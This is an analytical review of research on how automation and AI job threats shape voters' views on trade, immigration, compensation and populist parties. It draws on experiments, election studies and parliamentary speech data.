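
When the American National Election Studies asked in 2016 about the most important problem facing the country, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. In the same survey, workers in occupations with a higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after adjustment for education, income, party and nationalism. The pattern also held among people in jobs that face little competition from imports, such as teaching and waiting tables.

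A waiter whose job is threatened by machines but not by imports may oppose trade agreements because he misattributes the threat. His opposition could equally come from a desire for substitute protection or from general insecurity. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't ask workers what threatened their jobs. To separate them, researchers have to change what people believe about the cause of the threat.

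Zhang's experiments, described earlier, didn't change people's views on trade or immigration. Ladreit gives the cleanest test of whether people wrongly blame foreigners, because her control group read about the same layoffs but wasn't told the cause. If many of those readers had assumed that foreigners were responsible, naming machines should have reduced support for tariffs and immigration limits. On an index of the two policies, support fell by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to +0.05. That rules out a large effect of misattribution on the average person, at least for layoffs at a food manufacturer. People might be quicker to suspect foreign competition in clothing or car making.

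Ladreit nevertheless finds signs of misattribution among people who said a robot had once replaced them at work. In the control group, they scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on the nationalist index than otherwise similar people. Among participants who read that machines caused the layoffs, the gap was 0.20 and no longer statistically significant. In a third group, which also read that the US government ranks among the world's most effective, the gap was 0.05. She concludes that misperceptions about the cause explain part of the rise in hostility to trade and immigration after automation.

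The drop from 0.41 to 0.20 is weak evidence for this because it is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Combining both groups that read about machines gives a larger drop, of about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

More importantly, these people had told Ladreit that a robot replaced them, so they weren't blaming foreigners for their own job loss. The gap also shrank, from 0.32 to 0.17 and 0.03, among people who said that a foreign worker had replaced them. Some of them may have lost their jobs to machines, but they couldn't have learned that from a story about someone else's factory. A simpler reading is that people who have been replaced at work tend to suspect foreign competition when a story gives no reason for layoffs, and see less point in a tariff when they learn that the reason is robots. They would still be misattributing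 job losses, but other people's rather than their own.

In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) starts from a decade of national surveys in which Americans viewed technology favourably despite worrying that it would displace workers. She argues that people who like technology try to protect domestic workers by supporting policies that restrict outsiders instead of it, because they believe these policies could improve wages and job prospects.

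Ladreit's experiment supports this only in part. She reports that reading about automation had no average effect on support for trade or immigration restrictions, though the effects differed by party. But when participants could also choose to restrict companies' use of new technology, reading about automation made them more willing to do so. This makes it more likely that some of Di Tella and Rodrik's participants chose import limits because they had no option to limit machines.

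Both experiments point to partisan differences. Republicans may be more likely to see limits on trade and immigration as the solution because their politicians have proposed them for years. If so, the demand for tariffs after automation depends partly on what parties say.

### Why nationalists might treat robots and imports differently

Chaudoin and Mangini think economic nationalism can explain why populists talk about trade, without assuming ignorance or misplaced blame. In their model, an economic nationalist wants her country to be self-sufficient, so she dislikes imports and values exports. A tariff reduces imports, but limits on automation may reduce exports if her country sells advanced technology. She could therefore want to restrict offshoring but not automation, even if both destroy the same number of jobs.

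The model divides society into winners and losers from an economic shock. Their incomes are

winners: I + αA(p) − t

losers: I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

Here I is each group's income before the shock, and A is society's total gain, which shrinks as p, the government's restriction of the shock, increases. Because α is greater than 1, the winners gain more than the total and the losers lose. The government can also take an amount t from the winners, but the losers receive only ℓ(t) because taxes and transfers waste some money.

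In Chaudoin and Mangini's numerical example, I is 10, α is 1.25, A(p) is 10 − p², and ℓ(t) is the natural logarithm of t + 1. If the units are billions of dollars, the winners end up with $22.5 billion and the losers with $7.5 billion without government action.

Suppose a citizen wants to give the losers $1 billion back. A transfer would cost the winners $1.7 billion, because some of the money is lost in the process. A restriction strong enough to return the same amount (p = 2) would shrink the total gain from $10 billion to $6 billion and cost the winners $5 billion. Someone who cares only about incomes would choose the transfer, whatever caused the shock.

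Now suppose she is a nationalist who would give up $4 billion of the winners' income to avoid either the extra imports from offshoring or the loss of exports from limiting automation.

| Cost of giving the losers $1 billion, as she sees it | Transfer | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Offshoring | $1.7 billion | $5 billion − $4 billion = $1 billion |
| Automation by domestic firms | $1.7 billion | $5 billion + $4 billion = $9 billion |

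She prefers a tariff after offshoring and a transfer after automation. In the full model she can combine the two. The more she uses one, the less she needs the other, because a tariff that saves jobs leaves fewer people to compensate.

The model can explain why a populist would rather campaign against offshoring, since nationalists agree about restricting it, but not why automation would make anyone want tariffs. If anything, it suggests that domestic automation should support the compensation argument, because it pushes nationalists towards transfers.

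In September and October 2020, Chaudoin and Mangini tested the model on 3,154 Americans, who read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The cause was automation developed by American firms, automation developed by foreign firms, a move to other states, or a move abroad. Participants rated their support for higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and limits on replacing workers with automation, each from 0 to 100. Chaudoin and Mangini then calculated each policy's share of a person's total support. These are the estimates for the October participants:

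| Cause of the layoffs | Unemployment benefits | Tariffs | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation from American firms | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Automation from foreign firms | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Jobs move to other states | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Jobs move abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

As predicted, benefits got their largest share when American automation caused the layoffs and their smallest when jobs moved abroad. The best evidence for the model is that changing only whether the technology was American or foreign mattered: when it was foreign, 2.3 points moved to limits on automation, mostly from benefits.

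But these differences are small, and moving jobs abroad instead of to another state didn't significantly raise the share for tariffs, even though this comparison should favour the model most. Chaudoin and Mangini suggest that people saw offshoring as a bigger shock and therefore wanted more of everything. Total support was about 12 points higher after offshoring than after American automation. Multiplying the average shares by the average totals suggests that support for benefits was almost the same in both cases, at around 70 out of 100, while support for tariffs rose from about 58 to 65. So offshoring seems to have increased demand for restriction without much reducing demand for compensation.

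Only 63% of participants correctly recalled the cause of the layoffs at the end of the survey, so the true effects of knowing the cause may be larger. The main results show that a foreign source matters, but because they pool nationalists with everyone else, they don't show that a wish for self-sufficiency is the reason.

Chaudoin and Mangini also asked about immigration restrictions and found no large effects in a preliminary analysis. Most of the evidence that automation raises demand for immigration limits comes from comparisons between workers, not from experiments.

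### The importance of a foreign winner

When a company moves a plant abroad, foreign workers gain the jobs, but no comparable group gains them when it installs robots. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that this makes offshoring easier to politicise than automation. White Americans who already fear that their group is losing ground can see offshoring as another loss to outsiders, and populists can promise to fight those outsiders.

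In an experiment around the end of 2021, they asked 3,505 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people because it was moving production abroad, replacing workers with technology, or going bankrupt. Participants then rated how good different kinds of leader would be at preventing such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, offshoring raised support for leaders who would use force, ignore rules or help local people at others' expense by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Automation raised it by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither cause significantly raised support for political outsiders or for leaders who listen to the people.

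People were more likely to say that leaders should prevent layoffs caused by automation than layoffs caused by bankruptcy. The increase over bankruptcy was about half as large for automation as for offshoring.

Baccini and colleagues also asked participants to guess what share of the laid-off workers were white. Offshoring increased support for radical leaders more among people who thought it mostly hurt white workers. The effect was about 0.4 points larger for each 40-percentage-point increase in the guessed share. For automation, the increase was 0.15 points and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The study didn't randomise these beliefs, which were more common among older, rural and more nationalist participants.

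A more basic problem is that offshoring and automation differ in ways other than whether foreigners gain. When a plant moves abroad, the closure is visible and a tariff is an obvious response, while people tend to associate new technology with progress. Any of these differences could explain the result, even if people don't care whether foreigners gain.

Di Tella and Rodrik compared reactions to jobs moving to France and to Cambodia, changing only the country's name. Support for import limits was 6 points higher when the jobs went to Cambodia, so people care which foreigners gain. Mentioning unsafe conditions and child labour made no further difference, although people may already have assumed such conditions in Cambodia.

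The 2018 Spanish survey, in which worried workers wanted to slow technology, also asked participants about a company that was dismissing almost all its workers and moving production to another part of Spain, to Portugal or to China. The new site would either hire new workers or run entirely on robots. When the company hired workers elsewhere in Spain, 48% of participants wanted the government to prevent the move. This rose to 55% when it hired Portuguese workers and 57% when it hired Chinese workers. When robots would do the work, support for preventing the move was not clearly higher than 48%, even if the robots were in China.

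Spaniards therefore seem to have objected less to production leaving the country than to foreign workers getting the jobs. This is good evidence that it matters whether other people benefit from the job loss, and it doesn't depend on people misunderstanding the cause. The gap between Portugal and China was small, though, so the foreign workers' cultural distance mattered less than in the American experiment.

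The cause of the job losses made no clear difference to support for compensation. In every version, around 57% supported payments to the dismissed workers and about 79% supported training. In another part of the survey, participants chose which of two unemployed people should have priority for a guaranteed income. They chose people who had lost their jobs to technology about as often as those who had lost them to offshoring, and chose both much more often than people who had lost them through low productivity. People seem to want more restrictions when foreigners gain from the job losses, but they don't seem to see the dismissed workers as more or less deserving of help.

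People may also be easier to mobilise over trade than over automation. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots but not in those more exposed to import competition, although both had comparable effects on income.

### Does AI have a visible winner?

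AI may give politicians a human opponent, which earlier automation did not. Few Americans could name a company that makes industrial robots, but many people use AI products that carry the maker's brand, and the owners of AI companies are public figures. Magistro and colleagues see enough in common between attitudes to AI and attitudes to globalisation to ask whether AI will provoke a similar backlash.

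The earlier polls about taxing AI companies to fund training, and about moving half of their stock into a public fund, suggest that Americans are willing to make these companies pay. They don't show that seeing who gains from AI makes people want more redistribution, because support for taxing large companies is not new and neither poll compared AI companies with other profitable firms.

Other evidence supports the idea less. In Battiston and colleagues' study, a pessimistic speech accusing "tech tycoons" of taking the gains raised support for redistribution no more than an optimistic speech did. Sacchi and Buzzelli found less demand for strict rules when layoffs raised profits. But those profits went to employers, and people may feel differently about the companies that sell the AI.

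Even if voters come to blame AI companies, they may not want tariffs or immigration limits. The closest case in these experiments is the badly managed garment plant, where people blamed someone in their own country and asked for financial help rather than protection from imports. The comparison is imperfect, because failing managers don't get rich from the closure. But a campaign against American AI companies seems more likely to lead to taxes, public ownership or limits on AI than to immigration limits.

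That may change if the AI comes from abroad. Chaudoin and Mangini expect an influx of foreign technology to make nationalists want limits on all automation, including domestic automation. The foreign company that benefits would most likely be Chinese for Americans, but for many Europeans it is already American. If nationality matters as much as the model implies, Europeans should be keener than Americans to restrict AI at work. Battiston and colleagues' results don't clearly show this pattern. The pessimistic speech had a larger effect in Italy than in the United States but a smaller one in Germany. However, their speeches didn't mention where the technology came from.

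An experiment could test this directly by giving insurance clerks in several countries the same story about layoffs and varying whether the AI came from a domestic, American or Chinese company. The clerks would need to be able to choose among benefits, a tax on the AI company, limits on AI, tariffs and immigration limits. Without all of these options, researchers could again mistake a wish to restrict the technology for a wish to restrict trade or immigration.

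## Automation, AI and votes for populist parties

If the risk of losing a job makes workers want transfers, automation should help left-wing parties, which usually promise more of them, and to some extent it does. Owen (2020) analysed international surveys from 1995 to 2016 and found that workers in routine occupations were more likely to favour redistribution and to support either a left-wing party or a right-wing populist one. It is puzzling that so many of them chose right-wing populists, who have often opposed wider transfers.

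### Robots and the 2016 US election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) tested whether robots helped Donald Trump win. They used a shift-share design to measure each area's exposure to robots, based on its industry mix in 2011 and the growth of robot use up to 2015. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

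Before any adjustment, each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a Republican gain 2.0 percentage points larger. The estimate fell to 1.2 points after Frey and colleagues adjusted for demographics, manufacturing, offshoring, routine work and Chinese imports, and to 0.5 points when they compared only counties in the same state. Recent local shocks could have affected both a county's industries and its votes, so the researchers also predicted robot exposure from each area's industry mix in 1980. This raised the 0.5-point estimate to 1.3 points.

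The 1.3 figure implies that a county at the 75th percentile of exposure moved about 0.9 points further towards Trump than one at the 25th percentile. The average county moved 5.9 points, so robots explain only a small part of the swing. But the election was close enough for a small effect to matter. Frey and colleagues calculated that if robot exposure had grown 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency.

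This depends on which estimate they use. The last column below scales their results down in proportion to the smaller within-state estimate:

| State | Trump's actual lead, in points | Lead with 95% less robot growth, using the 1.3 estimate | The same, using the 0.5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.43 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.42 |

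With the smaller estimate, only Michigan switches to Clinton, and Trump still wins the election. With the larger one, Clinton wins the election, but she carries Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and without it she would be 12 electoral votes short. If that estimate were a few per cent lower, Trump would have won.

The larger estimate isn't obviously better. Using the 1980 industry mix avoids recent shocks, but places that specialised in cars and metals in 1980 had also been through decades of factory closures by 2016. Another method, based on robot adoption in ten European countries, gave an estimate of 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9, which is too imprecise to help.

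The car industry is a particular problem because it has most of the robots. In 2012, car-making regions had an unusual reason to vote Democratic, because Barack Obama's government had rescued General Motors and Chrysler and his opponent, Mitt Romney, had opposed the bailout. If the bailout mattered less to voters by 2016, the Republican vote would have risen most in the regions with the most robots, even if automation changed nobody's vote. This may be one reason the estimate shrinks so much when regions are compared within states.

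The Republican share can also rise without anyone switching parties. If 520 people in a town vote Democratic and 480 vote Republican, and 40 of the Democrats then stop voting, the Republican share rises from 48% to 50%. Chugunova and colleagues found lower turnout in counties with more robots, so some of Trump's gain may have come from workers who stopped voting.

Robots probably did help Trump a little. The claim that they decided the election is much weaker.

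### Exposed workers in Europe

County results can't show which people changed their votes. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) used surveys of individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

Current occupation is a poor measure of exposure to automation, because a man who lost an assembly job to a robot may now drive a van. Anelli and colleagues therefore used age, education and region to estimate how likely each person would have been to hold each job before robots spread. They combined these estimates with how easily machines can do each job and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. For example, a man who would have been equally likely to do assembly work, which scores 0.8 for automatability, or care work, which scores 0.2, has an average score of 0.5, whatever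 he does now. His exposure rises as his country installs more robots.

People with more exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. Their likelihood of doing so was 3.5 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers work. That is a large effect, since average support for these parties in the sample was about 5%. Exposed people also viewed their economic conditions more negatively and were less likely to have a permanent contract.

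A drawback of the measure is that education, age and sex predict radical right voting for many reasons besides robots. The result therefore depends on how well Anelli and colleagues separated the effects of these traits from the effect of exposure. They could do this only because robots spread faster in some countries and years than in others.

Money worries seem to matter too. Im and co-authors (2019) combined European survey data with estimates of how automatable each occupation is. According to an LSE blog post, the people most likely to vote for right-wing populists faced the highest automation risk and had incomes that barely lasted the month or fell just short. These voters should have had a lot to gain from transfers, so it is especially surprising that they didn't turn to the left.

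### Fear of losing standing

A popular explanation is status threat, the fear of losing social standing rather than income. Kurer (2020) argues in *The Declining Middle* that people turn to right-wing populists when they feel they are declining relative to others, not when they become poor. In his panel data, threatened routine workers moved to these parties while they still had their jobs.

Routine jobs usually disappear gradually. An insurer may stop replacing claims clerks who leave, so the remaining clerks keep their permanent contracts and fairly good pay while their occupation shrinks. IFOW, a British research institute, summarises an argument by Kurer and Bruno Palier that such workers respond to politicians who praise the value of ordinary work. Benefits may not appeal to them, because benefits would support them after they lost their jobs without recognising the value of their work.

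This account helps explain the otherwise surprising finding that the threat of job loss moves people to the right more than job loss itself does. But differences in turnout may explain part of that finding. If unemployed people don't vote, studies of voters will find few of them supporting any party, whatever their views.

In Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025), the political scientist Tarik Abou-Chadi describes evidence from 11 European countries between 2002 and 2018. He and Kurer measured a worker's unemployment risk as the unemployment rate among people of the same occupation, age group and sex. Going from low to high risk raised the predicted probability of voting for the radical right from 6% to 15%. A partner's risk also mattered, even for people whose own jobs were fairly safe.

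Abou-Chadi also reports that low-income Germans who had lived in the same neighbourhood for at least five years became more supportive of the far-right Alternative for Germany when local rents rose. The level of rents made no difference. He interprets both results as signs of status threat, the fear of losing a job or neighbourhood that gives people a place in society.

Neither result really separates status from money. Someone whose husband may lose his job or whose landlord may raise the rent also risks becoming poorer. In van Hoorn's study, people whose partners faced a higher risk of automation supported redistribution slightly more, which looks like a wish for insurance. The same kind of threat could lead a household to want better benefits, to vote for the radical right, or to do both.

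Comparing people's income with their rank is a better test. If a clerk's pay rises by 5% while everyone else's rises by 15%, she can buy more than before but has fallen behind. *Who Is Left Behind?* uses people's position in the income distribution to separate this kind of loss from worsening finances, and concludes that lost economic status drives radical right support. Jacobs and Kayser instead compare generations, and find that downward mobility is associated with far-right voting, while upward mobility has little or no detectable effect.

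These studies make status loss a plausible cause of radical right voting in general, but the evidence that it explains the effect of automation is weaker. In Anelli and colleagues' data, the link between robots and the radical right remained after they adjusted for status threat. The link should have disappeared if status threat fully explained it and the survey questions measured the threat well.

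### Other reasons the left gains so little

Trade unions may once have turned workers' grievances into left-wing votes. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) estimated union membership by region in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced the share of workers in unions by about a third of a standard deviation. Employment moved from highly unionised industries to others where few people had ever joined, but workers didn't clearly leave unions in the industries that installed robots.

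A factory worker who moves to a warehouse job with no union loses an organisation that explained low pay as a conflict with employers and encouraged her to vote for the left. If a radical right party then blames immigrants for her low pay, she may hear no competing explanation. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspected union decline was part of the reason for the turn to the right. So far they have shown that robots weaken unions, but not that weaker unions are why exposed workers vote for the radical right.

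Workers' votes could depend as much on what parties offer as on their fear of automation. Abou-Chadi argues that left-wing parties now present themselves as managers who solve problems one policy at a time, while the far right promises to restore a social order. Gonzalez-Rostani (2026) adds in *Elections, Right-wing Populism, and Political-economic Polarization* that parties' appeals to these workers depend on the electoral system. Voters also may not have to choose between nationalism and transfers, since Lall describes populist right parties as increasingly favouring welfare spending.

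Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for the mainstream left as well as for right-wing populists. The puzzle is therefore smaller than it looks in studies that cover only the radical right.

The radical right also did not grow mainly by taking voters from the left. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, reports that only a small minority of former social democratic voters in western Europe moved to the radical right. The foundation has a reason to prefer this conclusion, but its data come from several sources and countries. In *Dualization and electoral realignment*, Häusermann (2019) points out that unemployment and insecure work are most common among service workers, who mostly don't vote.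 She attributes the rise of right-wing populism to skilled and routine workers in manufacturing, who traditionally had secure jobs.

Automation seems to push some workers left, some to the radical right and some out of politics. This still weakens the compensation argument, because a government that wants to win back threatened workers can't assume they are voting for transfers.

### Does welfare spending prevent a backlash?

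If workers vote for populists because they fear losing their income, better income protection should reduce those votes, but it may do little if they fear losing their social status.

Gingrich looked at early retirement benefits, public services and labour market regulation, which countries had expanded to different degrees as industrial jobs disappeared. These differences had little effect on the votes of exposed workers. Where spending and regulation did matter, they were associated with more votes from these workers for both the left and right-wing populists, possibly because protected workers stay involved in politics.

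IFOW's *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* summarises Gingrich's explanation that material losses push voters to the left, while lost status pushes them to the populist right. On this view, governments should help workers become economic winners, not just compensate them for losing. That would require retraining and regional policy to succeed where they have often struggled.

King's College London's *Could better welfare support curb rise of populism?* (2026) describes a newer, more encouraging study by Chase Foster and Jeffry Frieden, who examined survey data and 134 national elections in 16 countries between 1990 and 2021. They found that populist parties did worse where governments spent more on unemployment insurance and programmes that help people back to work, even after adjusting for unemployment, economic performance, immigration and industrial decline. Cuts to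 unemployment protection were associated with more populist support.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they ask partly different questions. Here is an invented example in which a third of workers are exposed to automation:

| Populist vote | Low-spending country | High-spending country |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 18% | 14% |
| Other workers | 12% | 8% |
| All workers | 14% | 10% |
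| Gap between exposed and other workers | 6 points | 6 points |

Foster and Frieden found that populists do worse in high-spending countries, but spending doesn't weaken the link between automation and populism. This can't be the full explanation, because Gingrich also found little direct effect of spending on the vote. The policies also protect different people. Unemployment insurance protects someone who may lose her job next year, while early retirement does nothing for a 35-year-old worker.

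The studies may also concern different groups of people. Foster and Frieden found the strongest effects among current and former union members and people who had been unemployed for a long time, whereas Kurer's typical populist voter still has a job. Generous benefits might win over people who have already lost work without reassuring those who only fear losing it.

*Globalization and Automation Fuel Rise of Right-Wing Populism in Europe*, which covers 15 democracies from 1990 to 2018, is closer to Gingrich and concludes that welfare compensation appears ineffective. However, *Austerity and Populism* (2026), a review article, finds that austerity increases economically vulnerable people's votes for non-mainstream parties. Cutting social protection may therefore raise votes for these parties more than adding protection lowers them, perhaps because people notice losing a benefit they counted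 on more than gaining one.

All of this evidence comes from comparing countries or periods that differ in many other ways. It suggests that governments should be wary of cutting unemployment insurance while AI threatens jobs. There is much weaker evidence that new benefits would stop workers from voting for populists.

### AI exposure and AI hiring

European studies disagree about whether AI exposure is associated with support for the radical right. The 26-country study *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* finds that it is, and attributes the link to declining political trust and to workers blaming migration for the effects of technology.

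That explanation rests on a mediation analysis, which tests whether exposed workers have less trust and more hostility to migration, and whether those attitudes predict their votes. The surveys measured everything at the same time, so people may have distrusted politicians before their jobs were exposed. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released, so they may show how people in certain occupations already voted rather than how they reacted to AI.

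Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, find that AI helped the Democrats in the United States. They measured the growth in the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills, weighting each occupation by its share of local employment in 2009. Between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the Democrats did better in counties where AI hiring grew more.

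They suggest two reasons. AI hiring came with local growth, and moderate voters rewarded the president's party for it. AI hiring also attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. Consistent with the first reason, moderates in these places were less likely to be unemployed and more likely to approve of Joe Biden. Consistent with the second, the share of educated residents rose in Democratic strongholds, though not in Republican ones.

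The American and European studies measure almost opposite aspects of AI's effect on jobs. If an insurer dismissed 200 claims clerks and advertised for ten AI specialists, the European measure would count the clerks as exposed, because AI can do their tasks, while the American measure would record a rise in demand for AI workers. Both studies would be correct if the clerks turned to the radical right and the specialists voted Democratic.

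Most research on technology and politics has focused on people who lose from it or on very successful entrepreneurs. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll point out that this neglects the many skilled workers who gain modestly. Antoniades and colleagues help correct that but say little about how workers would vote if AI replaced them.

### Is the American effect believable?

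Antoniades and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. That increase is only about 0.1 percentage points in the AI share of vacancies. In a county with 5,000 vacancies and 100,000 voters, five more AI vacancies would correspond to 3,400 more Democratic votes.

That seems far too large for such a small change in hiring. It is more than three times the effect of a standard deviation of robot exposure in Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate, and slightly larger than the roughly 3-point fall in the Democrats' share of the national vote between 2020 and 2024. AI advertisements may reflect broader local growth, in which case the estimate isn't the effect of AI.

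Some of Antoniades and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with each other or with the 2024 election. If Democrats gain 3.4 points of the vote from Republicans, their lead should grow by 6.8 points. The paper reports that the Democratic margin of victory grew by only about 0.5 points, which makes sense only if it defines the margin differently. It also reports that AI hiring made Democrats 6.4 points more likely to flip a county. But Kamala Harris didn't win any county that Trump had carried in 2020, so AI hiring could at most have helped Democrats hold counties they already had.

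The design is also weaker than a standard shift-share study because it uses each county's own growth in AI advertisements instead of nationwide trends. A county that was booming for other reasons might both attract AI employers and have more satisfied voters.

They have some evidence against this. AI hiring had no comparable effect between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and the result holds after adjusting for robots, imports, COVID-19 and other local changes. It's plausible that counties with more AI hiring moved less towards Trump, but the estimated size of the effect shouldn't be used for predictions.

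The direction fits the robot results better than it first appears, because Democrats held the White House before both the 2016 and 2024 elections. Voters may have punished them where robots eliminated jobs and rewarded them where AI hiring brought growth. This would be ordinary economic voting, in which people judge the government by the local economy without wanting transfers or a populist leader.

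Elections under a Republican president can help test this. In the November 2026 midterms, AI hiring should have helped Republicans through economic voting, while an influx of educated workers should still have helped Democrats. The test is imperfect because Antoniades and colleagues expect moderates to matter less in midterms than in presidential elections.

### Candidates who promise protection

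Experiments can test whether threatened workers prefer populists or just anyone who offers to help. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches. The candidates promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand, using populist rhetoric, populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric, or neither.

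People were less supportive of protecting workers from technology than from the other two threats. But workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked candidates who promised to protect them, whatever rhetoric the candidates used. Populists therefore don't seem to be the only candidates who can attract these voters. A left-wing candidate, for example, could appeal to a worried claims clerk without attacking immigrants or elites.

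This suggests that routine workers did not turn to the left partly because left-wing parties did not seem to offer them enough. If right-wing populists were the only politicians who seemed to be on their side, these workers may have voted for them without much liking the rest of their programme. This explanation also fits Golin and Rauh's finding that bad news about people's own jobs had no clear effect on which party they intended to vote for, which may be because feeling threatened does not favour any party until one offers protection.

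Andrew Yang built his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination around job loss to technology and promised every American adult $1,000 a month. Antoniades and colleagues cite his failure to win broad support as evidence that the issue doesn't influence voters. This is weak evidence because Yang was little known and had never held office, and few people then had any experience of AI that could do their work.

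His offer also differed from the ones that worked in the experiment. Borwein and colleagues' candidates promised to protect workers from technology, which a clerk could easily take to mean that she would keep her job. A promise of money after she lost it might win fewer votes.

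## Whether governments could pass compensation for AI job losses

Even if threatened workers would vote for a party that promised them money, the promise helps them only if that party wins, passes the law and leaves behind a programme that later governments keep. Five tests of political feasibility follow from this:

1. Majority support: most voters favour the policy.
2. Strength of feeling: enough of them would change their vote over it.
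3. Willingness to pay: they still favour it once they know what it costs them.
4. A party to carry it: politicians with a chance of governing want to pass it.
5. Survival: it lasts when the economy, the government or the headlines change.

### How far a threat moves a national majority

Suppose half of all voters support higher unemployment benefits. News about AI then convinces 30% of voters that their own jobs are less safe, and support within that group rises by 6 percentage points. National support rises by 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 points, to 51.8%. If a third of these new supporters switch their vote to the party offering the benefits, that party gains 0.6% of voters.

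Party loyalty can outweigh an effect of this size. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans in the June poll supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. In an experiment in the same poll, the pollsters told a random part of the sample that the plan was Senator Bernie Sanders's. Republican support was 48% with his name and 59% without it. If Republicans are about a third of adults, an 11-point drop among them lowers national support by 3.7 points, about twice the 1.8-point effect of the threat in the example. Overall support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, although that difference is about as large as the margin of error.

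A much bigger threat would raise national support more. If 70% of voters came to believe they were at risk of losing their jobs to AI, and support among them rose by 15 points, national support would rise by 10.5 points. No experiment so far has frightened people that much.

In the United States, a lack of majority support isn't the main obstacle. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll of working-class voters in which even the least popular policy, an unemployment fund paid for by taxing large companies that replace workers with AI, had 69% support. The poll's sponsor, Working Families Power, campaigns for such policies, but other polls also find majorities for them.

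There is less evidence that voters feel strongly about the issue. Blue Rose Research concluded from a survey of 6,594 people in March 2026 that voters worry about AI job losses but don't see them as an immediate threat. When Verasight let people pick from seven policies on AI, only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing, but no policy attracted more than 40%. People want action but haven't settled on a policy, so a politician who neglects any one of these policies probably loses few votes.

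### Who pays when wages shrink

Support for compensation drops when people would have to fund it themselves, which is why most American proposals would tax AI companies instead. There is also a fiscal argument for taxing them. A commentary in Fortune notes that the federal government relies heavily on taxes on labour, so a shift of income from workers to capital would shrink the tax base just when the government had to pay for help.

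How much tax revenue the government loses depends on where the employer's savings go. Suppose an insurer replaces a $40,000 claims clerk with $10,000 of AI services. The government loses about $6,100 in payroll taxes, plus the clerk's income tax, and a 3% tax on the AI services would recover only $300. If the insurer keeps the other $30,000 as taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax brings in another $6,300, and the loss is fairly small. If competition forces the insurer to cut its premiums, the government recovers much less.

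### What parties say in parliament

The best evidence on whether parties would support compensation comes from Chueri and Törnberg, who collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Keyword searches in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model then identified the 5,317 that linked AI to work and labeled each by whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. The model's labels for whether a speech was about AI and work matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

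| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Infrastructure, help for firms adopting AI |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours |

Compensation came up only 125 times, or about four times per parliament in more than three years. Over a third of those mentions were about shorter working hours, not income. Regulation to protect jobs was also rare. Safeguards against displacement made up 27% of the responses involving regulation, or about 6% of all responses. The largest topic under regulation was copyright and the creative industries.

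Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI is a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and the radical left mainly favoured regulation in response. Greens leaned towards seeing a threat but split evenly between regulation and enablement. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but favoured enablement overall. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right spoke of opportunity in 80% to 86% of their speeches that took a clear view. Parties rarely mentioned compensation, and almost all of the mentions came from the left.

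Several studies find that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, but radical right parties' speeches about AI offer these voters neither compensation nor restrictions on AI. A rival party could try to win them over by offering either.

But counting speeches can miss changes made through bills and budgets. A government can raise unemployment benefits without mentioning AI, and a country with already generous benefits may have little to debate. The study covers only lower houses, so it leaves out some of the politicians most likely to talk about compensation, such as Sanders, who sits in the US Senate. It also ends in April 2026, just before most of the prominent American proposals. It counts a speech calling only for a robot tax as regulation, even if the speaker hopes to spend the money on displaced workers.

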